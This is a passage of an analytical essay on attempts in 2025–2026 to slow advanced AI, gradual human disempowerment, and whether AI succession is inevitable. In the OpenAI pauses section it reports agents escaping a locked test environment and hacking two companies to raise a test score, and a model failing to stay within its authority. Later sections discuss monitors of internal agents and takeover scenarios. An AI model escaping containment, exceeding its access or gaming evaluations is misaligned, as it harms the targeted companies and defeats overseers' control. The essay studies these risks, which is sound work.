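A universalist can accept everything in these two cases and reply that universalism is a claim about whether a path will be taken, not when. Only eleven years have passed since the 2015 statement and two since the warning about mirror life. People did eventually fly in balloons, but more than five centuries after the first paper sky lanterns.

The reply is sound within limits, because a short record without violations is weak evidence that restraint will last. No other team has announced a birth from an edited embryo since 2018. But if the chance of a new violation were 10% every year, there would still be a 43% chance of eight years without one, and a violation within a century would be almost certain.

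Longer records are more informative, but the required length rises quickly for smaller risks. To be confident at the usual 95% level that a constant yearly chance of violation is below some figure, we need about three divided by that figure in years without a violation. This is 30 years for a chance of 10% and 300 years for 1%. In the earlier example of a 10,000-year reflection, waiting was worthwhile only if the yearly risk of losing the choice was below about one in 21,000. Showing this with the same confidence from a clean record alone would take about 63,000 years, more than six times as long as the reflection.

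Years without a violation also count as evidence of restraint only if somebody could have broken the rule. There have been no such years for mirror life so far, since nobody has been able to create it. Once people can, a clean record will still be ambiguous, because if a violation would kill everyone, anybody alive to check the record will find it clean, whether restraint or luck prevented a violation.

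No length of time without a violation could refute universalism by itself. Evidence against it would have to show that the yearly chance of a violation is shrinking fast enough that one may never come. We might see this if many groups could use a technology and would profit from it, but fewer of them tried in each generation, even as it became cheaper. The evidence would be stronger if the restraint survived wars, changes of government and an occasional violation without imitators. Years when nobody knows how to create mirror bacteria provide no such evidence, but if this pattern lasted for a century after a dozen countries could create them, we would have good reason to doubt that anyone was bound to do so.

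By this standard, restraint on embryo editing looked promising for a while. China tightened its law after He Jiankui's experiment, and no one publicly followed him. The biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who had worked on embryo editing for six years, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone pushing it towards the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025. The pressure is now rising, as a universalist would expect.

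It could fall again if people lost the motive. Doctors in Philadelphia have treated a baby with a rare metabolic disorder by editing his liver cells after birth, and if such treatments became cheap, fewer parents would need an edited embryo. This would be the most durable kind of restraint, because no one would have to enforce it. The motive for making mirror life may already be weak, since almost everything useful that mirror bacteria could make is available in other ways.

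Mirror life seems to be a fair test of the universalist's view, because a society could create mirror bacteria, contain them and survive, which would make its branch viable. A universalist might object that a society that released a mirror bacterium might not survive, but that would exclude only branches where the bacteria escape. If the universalist also excludes the branch where they are contained, on the grounds that sensible people will always refuse the risk, then human judgement is deciding which branches come about.

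## The attempts of 2025 and 2026 to slow or halt advanced AI

Hardly anyone stood to lose money when biologists agreed not to create mirror life. But by the time people began a serious effort to restrain AI, some of the world's richest companies were already racing to develop it. Even so, the attempts since October 2025 are the closest humanity has come to deciding how capable it will let artificial minds become.

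### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, includes the group's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The group wants the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

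The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Meghan and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed a call to ban AI superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has collected more than 71,000 signatures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz cites the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the proposal and 5% supported the status quo. Campaigners' polls often favour their cause, but this gap is wide. An earlier letter from the institute, in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but they carried on.

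The ban would postpone a decision, much as a long reflection would, but it favours a human-directed future. A superintelligence that people could not overrule would hardly count as controllable, so the first condition excludes any machine-led future that arrives without human consent. A public that later wanted to hand over power could still do so. The signatories don't say who would enforce the ban, how many scientists make a consensus or which public has to agree. If Americans were in favour and Indians against, for example, it would be unclear whether the second condition had been met.

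### Anthropic's changed pledge

Companies can also make rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version in force from 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

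Anthropic's old promise required it to examine only its own models and safeguards, but now it also has to consider its rivals. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops while careless ones continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But if five companies adopted the same rule and were all within three months of one another, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all five had inadequate safeguards.

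### The employees' letter and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He added that the industry might have to pace AI development so society had time to "harden" against new capabilities.

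A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

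The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one. Mowshowitz defends this approach in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Companies and governments can't invent a way to check one another during an emergency, so someone has to prepare it beforehand.

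The letter gives some support to Teslo's impression that some builders want an outside force to stop them. More than a thousand employees of these companies said publicly that the means of slowing down did not yet exist.

OpenAI meanwhile slowed down on its own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it again paused training, along with evaluation, of its most capable models. Later that month Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits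 of its authority in internal tests.

OpenAI took these steps without waiting for its rivals to agree. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that, by the company's account, the September pause hurt its competitive position, and that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. But OpenAI was repairing faults and intended to resume afterward, so the pause did not decide whether advanced AI should exist.

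### Amodei's essay and the replies

In September, Amodei (2026) went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. One reason he gave was that AI systems have begun to do part of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand the results. He also thought the attack on Hugging Face showed what could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

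He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

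Supporters of earlier pauses have to answer the essay's argument about timing. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of AI in the models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

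Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also supported Amodei. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of the new models, but the companies could still use them internally to build more powerful ones. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

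President Trump refused. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." That view is close to the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first to build superintelligence gains power over everyone else. Anyone who believes this has little reason to let a competitor catch up. The reaction in China was also hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as describing the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

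The Chinese complaint has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A longer lead would let American companies slow down with less fear of losing it. But it would also give China less reason to trust a treaty proposed by the country restricting its chip supply.

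### The accord and the dialogue

On 29 September, about two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

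The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it might later make sense to turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one passed a demanding audit and the other an easy one.

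The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government had taken a slightly firmer step in June, when Trump signed an order creating a framework for officials to vet the most advanced models for national security risks. WBOC reported that the vetting could take up to a month before a model's release. The order can therefore delay a model's release, as Musk's suggestion would, but it doesn't restrict training.

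Trump had also agreed to talk to China. After he met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in a note to his next essay. If an escaped AI system attacked a Chinese power station, the two governments could use the channel to establish that nobody had ordered the attack. They did not agree to slow AI development, but a treaty to do so would probably have to begin with contacts like these.

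### How much slowing the companies offered in November

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published more detailed plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for an American law with five elements: risk assessments, independent tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

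Amodei wants a "speed limit" law that would bar a company from using a new frontier model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, so that people could study the model first. A regulator could extend the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow over time. The company also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and stopped the general release of new frontier models.

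The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver has to stop. He had taken Amodei's September plan to mean slowing to about 50 km/h, but after reading the new essay he changed the figure to 85.

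He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. However, the company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait. If, for example, each new model let researchers work one and a half times as fast as the old one, a 14-day wait would delay progress by less than five days, and six would delay it by four weeks. Even the 60- to 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would delay the final model by only four to six months.

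Their disagreement also depends on whether slowing down would help researchers learn where the danger begins. If it wouldn't, slowing down would only postpone the disaster. Amodei believes that researchers can learn this by studying the models they already have, in which case developers who slowed down might be able to stop in time. Neither Amodei's argument nor Häggström's metaphor establishes whether researchers would learn it quickly enough.

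Amodei opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the technology has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. A pause that every country joined would remove only the first objection, so in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz presses Amodei to say whether he would support one. If he would, he disagrees with people like Häggström mainly about what is achievable, and if not, about where humanity should go.

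Anthropic is still giving something up by delaying. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to security and safety, and was moving more than 100 other employees, though smaller-scale research went on. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so the delay could disappoint new investors. Rivals kept working, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes an AI entrepreneur, Brivael Le Pogam, who suspects that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from newcomers, which could be true even if Amodei is sincere.

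### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-meaning AI if it were too far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and it thinks every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

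Altman also asked who decides. In a post quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, he wrote that society will soon have to settle how much smarter than people AI may become. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that his plan relies on an agreement between laboratories, whereas Amodei's relies on law. The essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

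OpenAI prefers to base these limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in 20 every time, its perplexity is 20. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki has admitted that laboratories will find the figures hard to compare, and that the figures don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also compares a model with a text, so by itself it can't show how far the model has surpassed people.

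### What each attempt would decide

| Attempt | Who decides | What they decide | Does it bind? | For how long | What rivals may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Governments, if they adopt it | Direction: no superintelligence for now | No | Until both conditions hold | Anything, until a ban exists |
| Anthropic's February policy | Anthropic | Safety conditions | Only by the company's choice | Until Anthropic rewrites it | Anything, and a close rival can free Anthropic from having to pause |
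| Pacing the Frontier | Governments and companies, later | Tools for controlling speed | No | No fixed term | Anything |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Speed and safety conditions | Only OpenAI | Two weeks in August; no fixed term in September | Anything |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Safety conditions | Not legally | No fixed term | Train and release at any speed |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | How to discuss AI and report incidents | No limits on development | No fixed term | Anything |
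| Amodei's proposed law | Congress and a regulator | Speed and safety conditions | Yes, if Congress passes it | 60 to 90 days or more per frontier model | Foreign companies need not wait |
| Anthropic's November measures | Anthropic | Speed | Only Anthropic | 14 days per frontier model; at least six weeks for the next training run | Anything |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Laboratories, by agreement | Direction and speed: how far AI may exceed people | No | Limits rise over time | Anything, until they agree |

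Most of these attempts concern the speed of development or the precautions developers take. A company could keep every promise in the White House accord and still build a superintelligence that nobody could overrule, provided its auditors found during development that the controls worked as intended. It could also wait 90 days before each step and still move towards a machine-led future.

Amodei's law would do more than that if the regulator used its powers fully. According to Diario TI, he wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to be able to block the training or deployment of a dangerous model. An agency that kept refusing to let AI build its successors without human involvement would be choosing a direction with legal force. But the law would not require it to keep refusing, and a later government could appoint officials who would grant permission.

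Only the Statement on Superintelligence and OpenAI's November proposal are directly about how far machines should surpass people. Both favour human control, but neither is binding. OpenAI's limits would also rise over time, so people might end up supervising machines they understood less and less, even if each increase had seemed safe. So far, nobody has settled the choice between the two futures. People with a view about which to choose have been unable to enforce it, and those with the power to act have mostly decided how fast AI should advance over the next few weeks.

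### Promises that depend on rivals

The pauses are still evidence that a choice is possible. OpenAI stopped some of its training, and Anthropic postponed a model in the middle of a race, even though the laboratory employee who spoke to Teslo thought nobody could stop superintelligence from arriving. A longer halt would need the agreement of only a few companies. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier and that the others will find it hard to catch up. If so, a law that bound a handful of companies could slow the most advanced work considerably.

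A universalist would conclude the opposite. The delays with a stated length have lasted weeks, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause once competition made keeping it a disadvantage. Trump and Amodei disagree about slowing down, but both refuse to let China win. If each side will hold back only when it is sure the other will too, someone will eventually go ahead.

The strength of this argument depends on what the companies want. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, no matter what the others do. Suppose a company assigns a value of 4 to everyone slowing down, 2 to everyone racing, and 0 to being the only one to slow down. If it assigns 5 to racing while the others slow down, it will always race, and promises to slow down won't change that.

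But if racing alone is worth only 3, because the company fears what it might build, it would rather slow down with the others, and it should do so whenever the probability that they all slow down is above two-thirds. That condition is hard to meet with several rivals. If there are five, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the probability that they all do is only 59%, so the company races. If inspections raised each rival's reliability to 95%, that probability would rise to 77%, and the company would slow down.

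The public statements of Altman and Amodei fit the second case, though a company determined to race might say the same things. Their companies' costly delays are better evidence, because a company that always prefers to race would not usually accept them unless it badly needed to repair its systems or its reputation. The embedded evaluators therefore matter more than their modest role suggests, since they could give rivals a reason to believe one another. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them, but according to Mowshowitz, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

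Even if the companies are in a true prisoner's dilemma, this supports universalism less than it seems to. A race that nobody can leave would explain why someone obtains superintelligence, but if restraint always lost, the human-directed branch would be unlikely to survive.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its security work by January. Extending the delay while a rival overtook it would be stronger evidence of restraint than anything the company has promised, because its new policy makes a pause depend on having the lead, and it would have given that lead up.

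## How machines could come to lead without a decision

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of civilisation as companies, officials and ordinary people hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, until humans have little influence left. This could happen without a machine rebellion or a sudden laboratory breakthrough. It would also have no obvious culprits, whereas people who want to slow AI can name the companies that would have to stop.

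Their argument starts with the reasons institutions serve people. People can make them do so by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. But institutions also depend on people's work, taxes and consent, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the votes. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If machines can supply what people used to supply, institutions will no longer depend on people and may drift away from what people want.

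### One firm, five delegations

Imagine a furniture maker with 200 employees. It begins by letting an AI system answer customers' messages. Customers get replies in seconds, and two employees read a sample every day. A year later the system also orders timber and plans production, because it predicts demand better than the firm's buyers do. The buyers still approve large orders, but when they retire the firm doesn't replace them.

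Then a rival starts changing its prices every few minutes. The furniture maker lets its own system do the same, and since nobody can approve thousands of prices a day, a second AI system checks them. Soon the first system also proposes which products to drop and where to build. The directors vote on each proposal, but the last 60 worked out well, and nobody left at the firm knows the business well enough to challenge the next one. A bank then offers a cheaper loan if the directors promise not to overrule the system on spending, and they accept.

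Nobody at these meetings proposed that machines run the furniture trade. Each time the firm delegated work to machines, it saved money, and refusing would have been expensive. If it had always refused, and a rival of the same size had delegated the work and outgrown it by 5% a year, the firm's share of their combined sales would have fallen from half to 27% after 20 years and to 8% after 50.

### From the firm to the state

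The firm's employees were also other firms' customers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for one another and buying them with what they earn. If machines do the work, less of the money goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

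In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. In the extreme version, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Early signs could be misleading in both versions. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Owning shares might not protect people for long. England's landed aristocracy had most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

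Culture has also always depended on people to spread ideas. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep such an ideology going after its followers were ruined. Even a kinder outcome might leave people on the margins. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

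Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers have built schools to get skilled workers and extended political rights to get willing soldiers. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, can give their citizens less attention, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. It could also replace its police with machines that would be unable to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

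Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong and its citizens kept paying high taxes. Evidently, a government can stay responsive for reasons other than dependence on its citizens, at least when protections are already in place.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state would only move the problem if it tried to repair a damaged economy by taxing the machines and paying everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them. Companies grown rich from automation could also lobby against the tax, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing law and public opinion.

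### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Kulveit and colleagues think people can still prevent all this. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of teaching machines through rewards, thinks they can't prevent succession in some form. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable and gave four reasons:

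1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. Humanity has no unified view, but stopping one technology takes much less agreement than running the world. Governments agreed to ban CFCs, for example, while disagreeing about much else.

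Sutton's prediction about research resembles Bostrom's completion conjecture, and both depend on research continuing. The prediction is probably his safest claim. Developers could even build the machines before researchers gain the understanding he predicts, since today's developers do not fully know how their own systems work.

People would have to choose to go beyond human level each time they paid for a larger model. Sutton can answer that in a divided world somebody will always choose to. This is again the argument from many actors, which is strong only while many groups can afford to build such models and some of them want to.

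The claim about power is the weakest. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans seldom dominate the rest. People hold power through property, law, votes and armies, and a machine has none of these until somebody gives it access. But a superintelligence might exceed us as much as we exceed chimpanzees, in which case it could take what nobody gave it. Kulveit and colleagues offer a more ordinary mechanism, in which competition rewards whoever hands the most authority to the most capable machines. The outcome then depends on whether people could agree to stop, and Sutton assumes that they couldn't. Amodei assumes the opposite in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, where he writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it.

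Even if each of Sutton's four claims is likely, it also isn't certain that all of them are true. If each had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 66%. His conclusion also covers both of the futures at issue here, because a world governed by augmented humans could be human-directed if they are still human beings.

### Whether succession would be good

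Something can be inevitable without being good, as death is for most people. Sutton has a separate reason to welcome succession, which he sees as a great transition in the history of the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds that understand and redesign themselves. He also thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that a Russian tired of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before joining it.

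Sutton added that any change should be voluntary. If succession is inevitable, it is hard to see how the change could be voluntary, because people can't decline what will happen anyway.

Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, argues that digital life could survive longer than a society dominated by humans. This is plausible because machines don't need food or breathable air and can store copies of themselves far apart. But survival has value only if what survives is worth having. Kulveit and colleagues recall Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children", which describes a civilisation that continues to grow after consciousness has disappeared from it, leaving no one to enjoy it.

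The entrepreneur Dan Faggella asks for more than longevity. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. The wine objection applies here, because we might not recognise such a being. Still, anyone who shares Faggella's hope has a strong reason to oppose gradual disempowerment. Competition favours machines that are cheap, fast and persuasive, whether or not they are worthy, so people who want a worthy successor have to keep the power to reject other candidates.

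### What the measurements show

Some of the most detailed figures on delegation come from AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of this work its model Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was rated as collaboration or higher. None of the work reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias they share could distort the whole index.

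In November METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, published an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Its main finding was that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, and its best guess was that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

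The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure is self-reported and has a different baseline from the 1.9, so the two are not directly comparable. But part of the difference probably comes from work that AI has not accelerated. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of new code, for example, has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

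Suppose a programming job takes 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the job takes 28 hours, and review takes up 71% of that time. The obvious way to save more time is to let AI do the review too, just as the furniture maker let one system check another's prices.

Outsiders can verify little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says publishing the evidence could have shown rivals how to go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence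 on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November, the company revised its assessment and announced that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. The company judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

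These numbers don't show that people have lost control of Anthropic. Like the city whose machines run every train, the company could delegate most of its work and still control what matters more. People would have lost control if they no longer set the goals, couldn't recognise bad work, or couldn't take the work back. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose tracking both the extent of automation and whether oversight keeps pace with it.

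Anthropic's figures on supervision are more relevant to control than the 26%. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. That may be the best use of people's time, but it means they rely on machines to identify which agents need their attention.

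The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the path Anthropic believes it is on, in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would be human-directed by this report's definition if its staff could really correct what the machines did. Each employee would be answerable for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do today.

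### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would hand over their civilisation with so little resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that worsens the loss of human control, and leave out feedback that would resist it, such as new laws, strikes and open conflict between those who live off AI and those who have lost by it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI.

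He also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social security, the Chinese Communist Party controls its economy tightly, and the United States leaves AI companies largely alone. He expects AI to spread through these societies at different speeds and with different results.

Jedlička calls his alternative a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of superhuman AI disrupts society enough to redirect the technology, possibly before any such AI exists. A forecast of machine rule could then prove false because it alarmed people into acting. Believing that technology is unstoppable can make people passive, as critics of technological determinism fear, but it can also lead them to resist it.

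The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because the companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. But Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would resist or how, and Jedlička is right that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

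His own examples show how resistance can fail. He accepts that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. He also concedes that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

By then a backlash might come too late. The writers had leverage in 2023 because the studios couldn't make films without them. A strike by workers whom nobody needs achieves little, and a government with automated police has less to fear from a riot. Both accounts could therefore be right about different periods. An early backlash could change the course of AI, while a late one would face institutions that could do without the protesters.

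### When refusing is cheapest

People can still refuse a path that nobody chose, but the price depends on when they do it. The furniture maker would have faced these costs:

| What the firm hands over | What it loses by refusing | What it needs to take the task back later |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages | A few salaries | Some weeks of hiring |
| Buying and production planning | Savings on timber and storage | Experienced buyers, while it still has some |
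| Prices, and the checking of prices | Some sales to faster rivals | New staff who understand the trade, and time to train them |
| Products and investment | Some growth | Managers who can run the business after years without practice |
| The right to overrule the system | A cheaper loan | The bank's consent, or the cash to repay it |

If the firm refused to automate its messages, it would give up a real benefit to avoid something it could easily reverse. If it waited until after the loan, it might be unable to refuse. The best time to refuse is when the firm is about to hand over the checking along with the work and let its last buyers go. It could still automate most of its pricing if it kept a few people who understood the prices and a way to set them by hand. Three such people at $50,000 a year would cost a firm with sales of $40 million less than 0.4% of its revenue.

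Even keeping the ability to take work back from machines puts a firm at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same, so a rule requiring it would have to bind them all. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to evade it, and that countries that give up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. These problems apply less strongly to this modest rule than to a ban on automation, which is a reason to prefer it.

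For a state, the equivalent moment comes before it can fund and defend itself without its citizens, while they can still insist on human judges, soldiers and auditors. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work of managing gradual loss of control will come later, when societies integrate AI and meet people's economic needs. People who have lost their wages will need that help, but if they have also lost their bargaining power, they will depend on the goodwill of whoever provides it.

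AI laboratories may reach this point earlier than most institutions. Human review is already holding up work at Anthropic, and Rodriguez points out that each faster round of development leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next. As the models improve, letting them check one another will become more tempting.

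## Whether both futures can exist side by side

Some firms and countries will probably insist on being able to take work back from machines, while others hand it over for good. If the two groups could stay on separate paths permanently, both the human-directed and machine-led futures would come about, and humanity would never have to choose between them.

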